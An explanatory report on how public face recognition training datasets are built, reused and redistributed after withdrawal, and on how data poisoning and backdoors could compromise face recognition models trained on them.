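# Security risks of public face recognition training datasets

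## What does a face recognition system learn from, and what is data poisoning?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to decide whether they show the same person. Verification, such as unlocking a phone, compares a face with one stored record, while identification, such as a police search, compares it with many. Current systems do both with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable internal numbers. During training, software runs many examples through the network and adjusts these numbers whenever the output is wrong.

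A face recognition system learns from photographs, often millions of them, and most public collections consist of pictures from the web. Whoever compiles and publishes such a dataset is its curator. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that curators harvest material from anonymous and unverified sources, which is nearly the opposite of ordinary computer security, where outsiders are kept away from anything important. An outsider who changes some of that material may be able to change the finished system. Data poisoning means changing training data in order to change how the trained model behaves.

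### One photograph, from camera to match

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs an employee. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on whole face recognition systems, describes the usual sequence of steps and gives some concrete sizes from the systems built for its tests.

A first network, the detector, takes the whole picture at 640 by 640 pixels. It outputs a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks, including the eyes. The software then aligns each face using geometry, with no learned model. It rotates and scales the face until the eyes sit at the same two spots in every crop, which removes differences of pose that are irrelevant to identity. A second network, the antispoofer, checks that the face belongs to a live person and not a printed photograph or a video on a screen. The system stops processing any face that fails this check.

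The third network, the feature extractor, turns the aligned face, now 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. A matcher then compares this embedding with the gallery, the stored embeddings of enrolled people. It usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle widens. If the cosine reaches a threshold, the door opens. The system's designer picks the threshold after training. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more employees.

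Each of the three networks needs its own kind of labelled photograph. These are the public datasets that Le Roux and colleagues used:

| Network | Label on each training image | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Boxes around the faces, and landmarks | WIDER-Face |
| Antispoofer | "Live" or "spoof" | CelebA-Spoof |
| Feature extractor | Identity label: a name or number for the person | MS1MV2 |

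Some real products add a network that rejects poor-quality images, and some run several networks in parallel on shared features. Le Roux and colleagues note that the best antispoofing data in industry is private, so the middle row probably describes research practice better than commercial practice.

### How identity labels become distances

To train an extractor with identity labels, engineers attach an extra layer that predicts which person in the dataset each photograph shows. This task is called closed-set recognition because it covers only people seen in training. The office door instead needs open-set recognition, which also works for people who were not in the training data.

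The extra layer holds one list of 512 weights per person, and each list acts as a kind of centre for that person's embeddings. A loss function scores how far the current output is from what the labels demand, and training pushes the loss down. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed one of the most widely used losses for faces, the additive angular margin loss, which simplifies to:

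$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{1\le j\le n,\; j\ne y_i} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]}\Bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in a training batch, indexed by $i$, and $n$ is the number of people in the dataset. The identity label of image $i$ is $y_i$. The angle between the image's embedding and the centre of person $j$ is $\theta_j$, so $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle to the centre of the labelled person. Before computing the angles, the software scales every embedding and centre to length 1, so they all lie on a sphere in 512 dimensions and differ only in direction. The factor $s$, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, multiplies the cosines so that small differences in angle produce large differences in loss. The margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

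The margin changes how training handles a photograph whose embedding lies 40 degrees from the right person's centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. With $m=0$, the loss is practically zero because the right centre is closer, so training leaves the embedding almost unchanged. With the margin, the formula treats 40 degrees as about 69, so the wrong centre appears closer and the loss rises to about 8.7. Training then keeps pulling the embedding inward until it is at least 29 degrees nearer to its own centre than to any other. This produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them. Deng and colleagues found that the angle to the correct centre fell from around 90 degrees at the random start to around 30 at the end of training.

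Without a margin, training only puts embeddings on the correct side of a boundary. That is enough for naming people in the training set, but it leaves the embeddings of one person's photographs too scattered for comparing people outside the set. Other researchers skip the naming task and train directly on triples of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The number of possible triples grows much faster than the dataset.

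After training, engineers remove the extra layer and the list of names with it. The remaining network turns any face into 512 numbers. Learning to tell thousands of people apart across changes of lighting, age and pose teaches the network features that also differ between people outside the dataset. No theorem guarantees this, but tests support it. In 2018 Deng and colleagues trained an extractor on half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, excluding anyone who also appeared in the test sets. The extractor then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with 99.53% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, and 95.15% on a harder set built around age gaps. Liu, Wen and colleagues argued in *SphereFace* (2017) that open-set recognition is essentially a matter of learning a distance, and *SphereFace Revived* (2021) adds the common observation that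 keeping embeddings on a sphere helps them generalise.

In open-set recognition, a fault that an extractor learns from one public dataset can spread to every office, phone or airport that installs the extractor, even if nobody enrolled there appears in the dataset.

### Training data and the gallery

Training data is used only before the system is installed, to set the extractor's internal numbers. Each installation has its own gallery. Enrolling a new employee adds an embedding to that gallery without changing the extractor.

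Some papers blur this distinction because some systems fit a small classifier to the embeddings of enrolled people, and the papers call those embeddings training data too. Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) attacked such a classifier in *Fishy Faces*. It used embeddings from a ready-made extractor called FaceNet, which the attack did not change. In their most successful attacks, a single crafted image among the classifier's training examples raised the authentication error above 50%.

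Some systems also update their stored records automatically, adding new images of the owner after a successful unlock to keep up with beards and ageing. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes an attack that uses these updates to corrupt the gallery. The attacker presents a series of disguised faces, each close enough to the stored record to be accepted and each slightly more like the attacker's own face. Every acceptance shifts the record, until the attacker can get in without a disguise, and the owner notices almost no change. Against networks published between 2015 and 2018, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker had a copy of the extractor, and in around 15% when the attacker had to prepare the disguises on a different one. These were simulations on stored photographs, so they don't show how well the disguises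 would work in front of a real phone. A check for updates that keep drifting in one direction caught more than 99% of the attacks by the second attempt, but it also flagged roughly 7% of legitimate updates. From here on, poisoning means changes to training data.

### The vocabulary, on a toy dataset

A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten people, with labels from 1 to 10 identifying the person shown. If an attacker alters 50 of the photographs or their labels, the poisoning rate, which is the share of training images altered in this way, is 5%.

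The crudest attack using those 50 is to swap labels, for example by marking half of person 3's photographs as person 4. Training then pulls one face toward two centres, which makes the two people harder to tell apart. Goldblum and colleagues class this as a training-only attack because the attacker doesn't need to influence the images the finished system later receives.

A backdoor does need that influence, because it is hidden behaviour that the network learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern or object, such as a small patch, a pair of glasses or a faint texture across the whole face. The attacker puts the same trigger on all 50 photographs so that the network learns to associate it with a result the attacker has chosen. Later, someone shows the trigger to the camera to activate the backdoor. Faces without the trigger give ordinary results, so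 a standard accuracy test can miss the backdoor completely. In the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues, the backdoored extractors that trained successfully scored about as well on normal faces as clean extractors did.

Poison-label and clean-label attacks differ in whether the attacker changes the labels on the altered images. In a poison-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to 50 photographs of persons 1 to 9 and relabels all of them as person 10. A curator who opens the folder for person 10 finds 150 photographs, 50 of them of other people. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to 50 photographs of person 10 and leaves the labels alone. Every photograph in the folder then shows the right person, so a curator could detect the attack only by noticing the trigger. Goldblum and colleagues also describe clean-label attacks with no visible trigger, in which the pixel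 changes are so slight that each image looks like its original.

Clean-label poisoning of a single person can alter at most that person's images, which in the toy dataset means 100 images, or 10%. MS1MV2 contains 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, so an average person accounts for about one image in 85,000. Published poisoning rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each clean-label rate is a share of. Le Roux and colleagues list a rate of 5% for their poison-label attacks on extractors and 30% for the clean-label ones, but the 30% cannot be a share of the whole dataset when all the altered images belong to one person.

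### What an attacker might want, and what it takes

To impersonate someone through a backdoor, an attacker needs poisoned images in the training data and must appear at the camera with the trigger. Open-set recognition adds a complication that the toy dataset doesn't show. Person 10 was a label in the extra layer, which the engineers discarded, and the real person 10 has most likely never enrolled at the office in question. After training, the model still maps faces with the trigger to a region of the embedding space, but those faces match nobody until someone's stored embedding lies in that region. Le Roux and colleagues therefore assume an insider who wears the trigger while enrolling, after which anyone with the same trigger matches the insider. This means the attacker has to control some training images, one enrolment and what the camera sees. Researchers have also tried to do without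 the insider by making a trigger match many people who enrolled normally, but with much weaker results.

**Avoiding recognition.** A trigger could in principle do the reverse and move the wearer's embedding away from the wearer's own record. This would require poisoned training images and an appearance at the camera, but no insider. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this. Privacy researchers have worked more on cloaking, in which people alter their own photographs before posting them so that face recognition trained on them fails. A cloaker controls only those photographs. Goldblum and colleagues list several cloaking tools from 2020 and report that Fawkes was ineffective against real-world systems, while LowKey evaded commercial ones. Cloaking is difficult partly because one person's altered photographs hardly affect an extractor trained on tens of thousands of other people, and that extractor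 can still produce a usable embedding of the person's face. Cloaking should be more likely to work where the altered photographs end up in the gallery.

**General loss of accuracy.** An attacker can lower a model's overall accuracy with wrong labels alone, without using a trigger or going near a camera. This probably takes a great many wrong labels, because face datasets already contain plenty. In the later journal version of their paper, Deng and colleagues write that most face datasets come from internet searches for the names on a celebrity list, which produces ambiguous and inaccurate labels. These errors lower accuracy and take a lot of work to remove. One earlier team needed 50 annotators for a month to clean a dataset of 1.7 million images. Deng and colleagues responded with a version of their loss that gives each person several centres, so that mislabelled photographs tend to gather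 around a minor centre and leave the main one in place. They intended it for datasets in which around half the images are noisy. Adding a few thousand wrong labels to such a dataset may achieve very little, although the existing noise would make the deliberate errors hard to pick out. Goldblum and colleagues describe an extreme variant that alters every image in a dataset so that models trained on it are useless. Only someone who controls the entire dataset could do this, and the motive they give is defensive. A social media company could alter its users' pictures to keep competitors from training on them.

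## How are public face datasets assembled?

Early face datasets came from photo sessions. From December 1993 to August 1996, a team from George Mason University and the US Army Research Laboratory took 14,126 images of 1,199 people for FERET, a research programme that needed a common set of faces for testing recognition software. According to the Face Recognition Homepage, a directory of resources for the field, the goal was a large database gathered by people other than the algorithm developers. Because the team took the pictures and knew who each subject was, it didn't have to trust outsiders for the images or identity labels.

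Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) built *Labeled Faces in the Wild* from existing photographs in news articles on the web instead of taking new ones in a studio. They reasoned that arranging enough variety by hand takes an enormous amount of labour, and that nobody knows what share of the subjects should, for example, wear sunglasses, have a beard or smile. News photographs come with a natural mix of these features, but the mix is biased. The photographs rarely show extreme lighting, and the face detector the researchers used let through few side views.

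Neural networks then made web collection nearly unavoidable. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, complained that several groups were reaching 97% to 99% accuracy with large private datasets while other researchers had no comparable training data. By 2015 Google had trained a model on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. No university could photograph people on that scale, so curators automated the collection.

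### The usual procedure, step by step

Most later datasets follow roughly the same sequence of stages. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) is a convenient example because it gives the number of images left after each stage.

The curators began with the names of 500,000 public figures from Freebase, a public database of facts about people and things. Curators usually pick famous people because the web has many photographs of each. For every name, annotators looked at 100 results from Google Image Search and kept the name only if about 90% or more showed the same person. This took three months and left 9,244 names. At this stage, the curator relies on the database to list real and distinct people, but the database is imperfect. One musician was listed twice, as "Will I Am" and as "William James Adams".

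Software then searched Google Images for each name and downloaded 1,000 pictures, plus 200 more with "sideview" added to the search and another 200 with "very young". That produced 12.94 million images, each labelled with the name the software had searched for. The curator therefore controls neither the initial label, which comes from the search engine, nor the image, which comes from whichever website the search engine linked to.

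Face detection came next and left 7.31 million images. At this step the curator relies on a detector and also needs a rule for photographs with several faces. For WebFace260M, a later dataset, the curators kept the largest face, which will sometimes belong to somebody standing next to the person they searched for.

To remove wrong faces automatically, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier for each name, using the top 100 search results as examples of that person. The classifier used embeddings from a network that an earlier project had trained on an older dataset, VGG Face. After checking the images of 500 people by eye, the team dropped every face that scored below 0.5 out of 1, which left 6.99 million. The filter relies on the search engine's top results and the older network, so it catches scattered mistakes more reliably than consistent ones. Couples and band members who always appear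 together could score very highly under the wrong name, since the classifier had learned from mixed examples. This weakness also matters for poisoning, because a group of wrong photographs that resemble one another is harder to detect than a single one.

The same picture often appears at several web addresses, sometimes with slightly different colours or compression, so comparing files bit by bit would have missed many copies. Software instead grouped the images by visual similarity and kept one from each group, leaving 5.45 million. Huang and colleagues had faced the same problem with news photographs, where recropping and resizing had produced files that differed numerically but looked identical. They counted any two images from the same original photograph as duplicates.

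The last stage combined people and software, and took annotators 21 days. A retrained network sorted each person's images into groups with high, intermediate and low scores. If the high group contained several different people, the annotators cleaned all three groups by hand. If it looked clean, they cleaned only the low group and a new model cleaned the intermediate one, so an image with an intermediate score could enter the dataset without anyone looking at it. The final dataset has 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, and the target was for more than 96% of the images in each folder to show the right person.

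Yi and colleagues built CASIA-WebFace from IMDb, a film and television database, rather than from search engine results. Each celebrity on IMDb has a main photograph and a gallery of other pictures with name tags. To label the faces in each gallery picture, an existing face recognition engine compared them with the main photographs, and the tags limited which names it could choose. People then checked the results and deleted wrong faces. The team started with 903,304 images of 38,423 people and ended with 494,414 images of 10,575, after dropping 1,043 people whose names also appear in Labeled Faces in the Wild and everyone with fewer than 15 images. The team trusted IMDb for both the pictures and the tags, some of which were missing.

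Finally, the curator publishes either the image files or a list of web addresses with labels. Users have to trust the curator's copy if they get the image files, but if they get a list, they also have to trust every website on it at the time they download the images.

### Five builds compared

Huang and colleagues built Labeled Faces in the Wild from news pictures in which a Berkeley project had automatically matched faces to names in the captions, with about 77% accuracy. They ran a face detector over the pictures. An operator then checked each detection, discarded anything that wasn't a face, and named the person from the caption or from general knowledge. Faces that nobody could name were dropped. The dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Because 4,069 of those people appear only once, the dataset suits testing better than training. Huang and colleagues warned that a wrong caption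 could still have produced a wrong name.

**VGG Face.** In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) aimed for many images per person and collected 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, about 1,000 each. Software did much of the labelling and people checked it. A smaller version has 800,000 images, from which annotators removed wrong faces. The curators published web addresses for the images. According to the University of Central Florida's *VGG & VGG2* page, each celebrity has one text file containing the image addresses and the position of the face in each picture.

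*MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) ranked people in Freebase by how often they appear on the web and took the top 100,000. Search engines supplied about 100 images of each person, or around 10 million in total. Every label is a Freebase key, which distinguishes the actress Anne Hathaway from Shakespeare's wife of the same name, but the images under each key still depend on what the search engine returned.

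Guo and colleagues at Microsoft labelled about 30,000 candidate images for their test set themselves, which took hundreds of hours. At least two of them judged each image, and they opened the original web page when in doubt. They did not clean the training set by hand, partly because of its size and partly because neural networks tolerate some wrong labels. One of their examples of an error is a picture filed under Steve Jobs that blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film. They released small copies of the original pictures together with cropped faces.

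Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues built the MegaFace dataset from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr because they wanted close to a million different people and couldn't find that many celebrities (*The MegaFace Benchmark*, 2015). They started with 100 million photographs that Yahoo had released as a research collection under Creative Commons licences. Their software made repeated passes through 500,000 user accounts, taking one photograph with a large enough face from each account in each pass. Without names to identify people, they assumed that different accounts mostly show different people and that two faces in one photograph belong to two people. The resulting dataset contains 1,027,060 photographs of an estimated 690,572 people.

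These guesses were good enough for the original purpose, because the photographs served as a crowd of strangers in a test gallery, where a few repeated faces do little harm. Training needs better labels. The University of Washington later released a separate training set from the same Flickr collection, with 4.7 million faces and 672,000 identity labels.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) built *WebFace260M* from one million names on the MS-Celeb-1M list and three million from IMDb. They collected 200 pictures from Google Image Search for each of the most prominent 10% of people, down to 25 for each of the bottom 40%. After face detection, 260.9 million faces remained.

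Zhu and colleagues cleaned the images entirely by software. They trained an extractor on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and used it to compute an embedding for every face. Within each folder, the software grouped similar embeddings and kept only the largest group, provided it had at least three faces. It then compared folders by the average direction of their embeddings. If the cosine between two folders was above 0.7, it merged them as the same person. For a cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, it deleted the smaller folder. The team then trained a new extractor on the cleaned images and repeated the process on all 260.9 million faces, for three rounds in total. Finally, they removed duplicates and people who appear in standard test sets. The resulting dataset, WebFace42M, has 42.5 million faces, about one in six of the originals, from about 2.06 million people. *WebFace260M* (2022), a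 later version of the paper, reports the same sizes and adds a collection of masked faces.

The largest-group rule assumes that most search results for a name show the right person. That is reasonable for a film star but less safe for somebody with 25 results, where a small cluster of similar faces can determine which person the name is matched to. Cleaning can also make one dataset depend on another. The images in the first version of WebFace42M were selected using an extractor trained on MS-Celeb-1M, much as VGG Face's network was used to help select those in VGGFace2. Zhu and colleagues report about 40% fewer errors on a difficult test set than the best earlier results from public training data. This is good evidence that the cleaning removed ordinary noise, but weaker evidence that it removed deliberate tampering, which accuracy tests can miss.

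| Dataset | People | Images | Source and identity labels | Form of release |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) | 5,749 | 13,233 | News photographs; people named each face with the help of captions | Image files |
| PubFig (2009) | 200 | 58,797 | Web photographs of public figures; one name per image | Web addresses |
| FaceScrub | 530 or 695 | 107,818 or 141,130 | Search results for names from IMDb | Web addresses |
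| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 10,575 | 494,414 | IMDb galleries; software matched faces to name tags, people checked | Face images, on application |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2,622 | 2.6 million | Web photographs of celebrities; software and people together | Web addresses |
| MegaFace (2015), test gallery | about 690,572 | 1,027,060 | Flickr; identities guessed from accounts and group photographs | Image files |
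| MegaFace, training set | 672,000 | 4.7 million | Flickr; automatic | Image files |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | 100,000 | about 10 million | Search results for people in Freebase; no cleaning by hand | Image files |
| VGGFace2 (2017) | 9,131 | 3.31 million | Search results for people in Freebase; software and annotators | Image files |
| WebFace260M (2021) | 4 million | 260.9 million | Search results for names from Freebase and IMDb; uncleaned | Public |
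| WebFace42M (2021) | 2.06 million | 42.5 million | WebFace260M after automatic cleaning | Public |

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues counted 107,818 photographs of 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub dataset. *FaceScrub*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, lists 141,130 faces of 695 public figures. The counts are probably from different versions of the dataset.

Researchers still use some of these collections. In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues used MS1MV2, whose images come from the MS-Celeb-1M searches of 2016 or earlier. This one study doesn't show how common the old images are in 2025 and 2026 compared with newer sets. Researchers do have a technical reason to switch, because Zhu and colleagues found in 2021 that a tenth of their cleaned data, published as WebFace4M, gave better results than versions of MS-Celeb-1M of a similar size.

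### Three meanings of "crowd-sourced"

People call a face dataset crowd-sourced for three different reasons, and each gives outsiders a different kind of influence.

Some public face datasets are built from photographs that people uploaded for their own reasons. MegaFace is the clearest example. It draws on a Flickr collection that Yahoo had not assembled for face recognition, and the users were sharing wedding photos and selfies. Uploaders control what a picture shows but not whether a curator selects it. They influence its label only indirectly, through the account they choose or, on other sites, through captions and tags.

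In other cases, the curator sends pictures to paid workers on an online marketplace, who label them by answering a small question about each. For PubFig, Columbia University used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to record whether the lighting was frontal and whether the expression was neutral. Workers can also label identity. A dishonest or careless worker can then mislabel a picture but can't change the picture itself. VGGFace2 also used human annotators, though Cao and colleagues describe them as a team working to detailed instructions, which differs from an open marketplace.

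The third meaning covers photographs that recruited contributors take and submit for the project, usually of themselves. These contributors control both the picture and the claim about whom it shows, which gives them more control than a Flickr user or an online worker has. However, the curator can know who they are and ask for their consent. None of the datasets in the table were assembled this way, and neither was FERET, whose team took the photographs.

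### Why some curators publish addresses instead of images

A URL-list dataset contains links to images, which users download themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists storage costs, copyright and privacy as the reasons curators choose this form.

For the largest general image collections, storage decides whether to distribute the images or only their addresses. LAION-5B lists five billion image addresses with captions, which correspond to several hundred terabytes of data. Face datasets are much smaller. The MegaFace training set takes up 159 gigabytes with tight crops and roughly 900 with wider ones, while the file of addresses and face positions takes up 1.4. The address list is cheaper to host, but a university can host the images too, as the University of Washington did. PubFig has fewer than 59,000 images, so storage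 is very unlikely to have been the obstacle to distributing them.

Face dataset curators who withhold image files cite copyright as the reason. Columbia states on its download page that it cannot distribute the files to anyone because of copyright, and VGG Face's licence gives the same reason. The concern was justified, since many of the pictures listed in VGG Face belong to stock photo agencies, according to *VGG Face*, another Exposing.ai page. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues avoided the problem by using Creative Commons photographs, whose licences allowed them to release the images. Other curators released image files of similar material. Huang and colleagues released news photographs, and the Oxford group that had withheld VGG Face's images later released VGGFace2 as cropped faces.

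Distributing a dataset as a list of image addresses, rather than as an image archive, offers some privacy protection because whoever hosts a picture keeps some control over it. If a person has a photograph taken down, later users of the list can't download it from that address, whereas a copy in an archive stays there. Taking the photograph down doesn't remove copies that earlier users have already made.

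Whichever of the three reasons applies, users get a dataset that changes over time. Columbia University warned in its documentation that links would slowly disappear and make exact comparisons between experiments impossible. Many of FaceScrub's addresses have also stopped working. Two laboratories that download the same list in different years will therefore train on different images, even if nobody has tampered with anything. In December 2010, a year after PubFig's first release, Columbia added a short fingerprint of every image so that users could check whether a downloaded file was still the one it had indexed.

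## Where do the datasets go after release, and after withdrawal?

Datasets published as web addresses shrink as the links break, but those released as image files tend to multiply. Anyone who has downloaded the files can crop, clean or relabel them, merge them with another collection, and publish the result as a derivative dataset. They can also train a network on the files and publish only this pretrained model, which other people then use without handling the images. Both kinds of reuse can continue after the curator withdraws the dataset.

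### Reuse in about 1,000 research papers

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the reuse of three datasets. They chose Labeled Faces in the Wild because researchers cite it often, and MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because they were the most cited datasets withdrawn by their curators. DukeMTMC consists of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, and researchers use it mainly to track people from one camera to another.

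A paper that uses a derivative may cite only the derivative, so a search for citations of the original would miss it. The team therefore looked for mentions of derivatives in papers that cited each original, and kept the derivatives with at least 100 citations. In December 2020 they collected the papers that cited an original or one of these derivatives. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which version, if any, each had used.

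| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Papers read that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Repositories offering pretrained models | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives, made up of 35 datasets and six families of pretrained models. Five are cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, and five are versions of Labeled Faces in the Wild with cropped or realigned faces. Seven add labels such as gender or race. Twenty-one make a new use possible, including one that draws masks onto the faces. Each derivative gives someone other than the curator the chance to alter images or labels, by accident or on purpose.

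MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were both withdrawn in April 2019. In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times. Only 11 of those uses were of the original, while 17 were of derivative datasets and 26 were of pretrained models. DukeMTMC had 73 uses, 72 of them through derivatives. The sample covered a fifth of the papers on these two datasets, so the full totals for 2020 are probably around 270 and 365. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post the same team wrote before finishing the research, had already counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC and came out after June 2019.

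Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way or in review when the datasets came down, so these figures don't measure how many researchers ignored a withdrawal. They also exclude derivatives that the team didn't know about and almost all unpublished use by companies. The study is good evidence that use continued for well over a year, but it doesn't measure how much continues now.

Peng and colleagues couldn't work out which dataset a citation referred to in 42 of 446 cases. None of the 38 datasets they examined had a permanent identifier like the ones journal articles have. If somebody found poisoned images in one version of MS-Celeb-1M, researchers often couldn't tell from published papers which models were trained on that version.

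### From MS-Celeb-1M to a security study in 2026

Microsoft hosted the original dataset starting in 2016. Its licence allowed non-commercial research and prohibited users from redistributing the dataset or any derivative. While Microsoft hosted it, a researcher could in principle check a suspect copy against one downloaded from Microsoft.

The withdrawal followed an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, whose MegaPixels project documented where face datasets came from and who was using them. MegaPixels ran from 2017 to 2020, and its successor, the website Exposing.ai, launched in January 2021 (Harvey, *About*). The project collected papers that cite a dataset, confirmed that the papers used it, and mapped the authors' institutions. Harvey (2021) reports in *Microsoft Celeb* more than 100 confirmed papers for MS-Celeb-1M. The users included IBM, Hitachi, Huawei, the Chinese surveillance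 companies SenseTime and Megvii, and China's National University of Defense Technology.

The Financial Times reported on these uses in April 2019, and Microsoft took the dataset down within days. It drew so little attention to the removal that the press did not report it until June, when Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, wrote that the dataset had "quietly disappeared". *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times' second report, gives Microsoft's two explanations, that the employee who ran the site had left the company and that the research challenge was over. As Peng and colleagues point out, Microsoft never asked anyone to stop using the data. The licence disappeared along with the website, so people who later found a copy had no official page stating how they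 were allowed to use it.

Harvey found that by 10 June 2019, people in at least nine countries were redistributing Microsoft's dataset through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. Torrent software checks each piece of a download against a cryptographic hash supplied with the torrent. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, so these checks ensure that everyone receives what the uploader posted. They can't show whether the uploader posted what Microsoft had released.

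The site still listed the dataset by Guo and colleagues in June 2026. The listing has seven files, and the two large ones contain cropped faces, one aligned (91 gigabytes) and the other unaligned (155 gigabytes). The small copies of the uncropped pictures, which were also part of the 2016 release, are missing. Checking that the cropped faces are genuine would require either a hash saved from Microsoft's site or a copy downloaded before April 2019. If several laboratories had kept separate downloads and all of them matched the torrent, that would be strong evidence that it is genuine, but nobody is responsible for organising such a comparison.

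**MS1MV2**, the cleaned version that comes next in the lineage, spread through InsightFace, an open-source toolkit by Jia Guo and Jiankang Deng. Their instructions for training an extractor have only two steps, downloading a packaged dataset and running a script. An older version of the documentation offered the cleaned images through Baidu Drive and Google Drive. By May 2025, the toolkit had 25,069 bookmarks and 5,560 copies on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Those numbers don't count dataset downloads, but they suggest how many people have seen the instructions.

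Even somebody who had Microsoft's files would struggle to check MS1MV2 against them. InsightFace's software aligned and cropped every face and packed the results into one binary file, so no hash of an original image would match anything in the package. The checker would have to compare faces by visual similarity. Cleaning also removes images and may move some to a different label. The checker would find around four million images missing, and would have great difficulty telling tampering from cleaning without a log of every change.

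If the people who cleaned a dataset publish a hash, it is much easier to check a copy against their release. DeepGlint, a Chinese company, produced a different cleaned version with 3.9 million images, and *Asian-celeb dataset download link*, a repost on a programming blog, gives a hash for the archive. The hash is useful only if it came from DeepGlint, because whoever supplies the download link on a repost can also supply a matching hash.

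Another open-source toolkit, face.EvoLVe, supplies both face datasets and trained models. Le Roux and colleagues took eight datasets from it for their study of backdoors, whose latest version dates from January 2026. They used its copy of MS1MV2 to train the extractors and the other seven datasets for validation. They name the library but give no hash for the data. A third toolkit, GluonFR, uses training and test sets that were all converted by InsightFace's developers, according to its *Datasets* documentation page. Users of such packages therefore train and test a network on data from the same supplier.

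Le Roux and colleagues could probably tolerate an unnoticed fault in their copy of the dataset, because it would affect their clean and backdoored extractors alike, and their results depend on the difference between the two. A company that trained a product on the same copy would have no clean extractor to compare it with.

### Copies on offer in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a search for "ms1m" on Google Dataset Search, an index of datasets on the web, returned five listings. One was a copy of MS1MV2 on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. An individual user had last updated the copy in December 2024.

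In January 2025, Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, hosted MS1MV3, a later cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The page, *MS-Celeb-1M (v3)*, describes 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. This version comes from a face recognition contest at a leading computer vision conference in October 2019, half a year after the withdrawal. Harvey reports that Imperial College London and InsightFace organised the contest and let anyone download 25 gigabytes of cropped MS-Celeb-1M faces. In November 2019, researchers at Microsoft itself published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and re-released a smaller version of the dataset on GitHub.

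The person who uploaded MS1MV3 to Hugging Face wrote that the files came from InsightFace. On a second page, titled *MS-Celeb-1M (v3)*, the same user posted a recompressed copy of a reformatted copy and noted that the contents are identical after decompression. Anyone can confirm this by decompressing one set of files and comparing it with the other. Confirming that the files match InsightFace's release also requires InsightFace's files, and confirming that they match Microsoft's images is difficult for the same reasons as with MS1MV2.

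There is no sign that either uploader changed the files, and the Hugging Face user documented the source more carefully than many people would. But both are volunteers with no duty to anyone, and people who download from them have to trust that nobody tampered with the files.

### Models that outlast their training images

Nearly half of the 2020 uses of MS-Celeb-1M in the Princeton sample came through pretrained models. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering such models, and 20 were still available when they finished the study. In October 2025, a page called *Face Model Zoo* still listed a network that a university laboratory had trained in 2016 on about 8.5 million cropped face images from Microsoft's dataset.

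A pretrained model is often easier to obtain than the dataset behind it. InsightFace's Python package can download models automatically, so a programmer may never learn which photographs they were trained on. InsightFace restricts its models to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories carried a similar restriction. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues gathered anecdotal evidence from online discussions that companies commonly use models trained on research-only data, but they call this part of their work preliminary. Companies have little reason to publish better evidence.

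Unlike a dataset, a model file contains no photographs to inspect for security problems. A hash can confirm that two people have the same file, but it can't show which images the network was trained on. If some of those images were poisoned, the backdoor would be in the network's weights, and deleting every copy of the images would not remove it. Le Roux and colleagues list the use of pretrained models, outsourced data collection and outsourced training among the practices that expose a system to backdoors.

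Some projects reuse only the names from a dataset. Microsoft also published a list of a million names, with no pictures for 900,000 of them. Harvey describes a project, at a laboratory SenseTime shared with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, that used the list as search terms and collected about 7 million images of another 285,000 people. The curators of WebFace260M reused the list too. Both groups collected their own pictures, so a poisoned image in Microsoft's files wouldn't reach their datasets this way.

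### The case for withdrawal, and its cost

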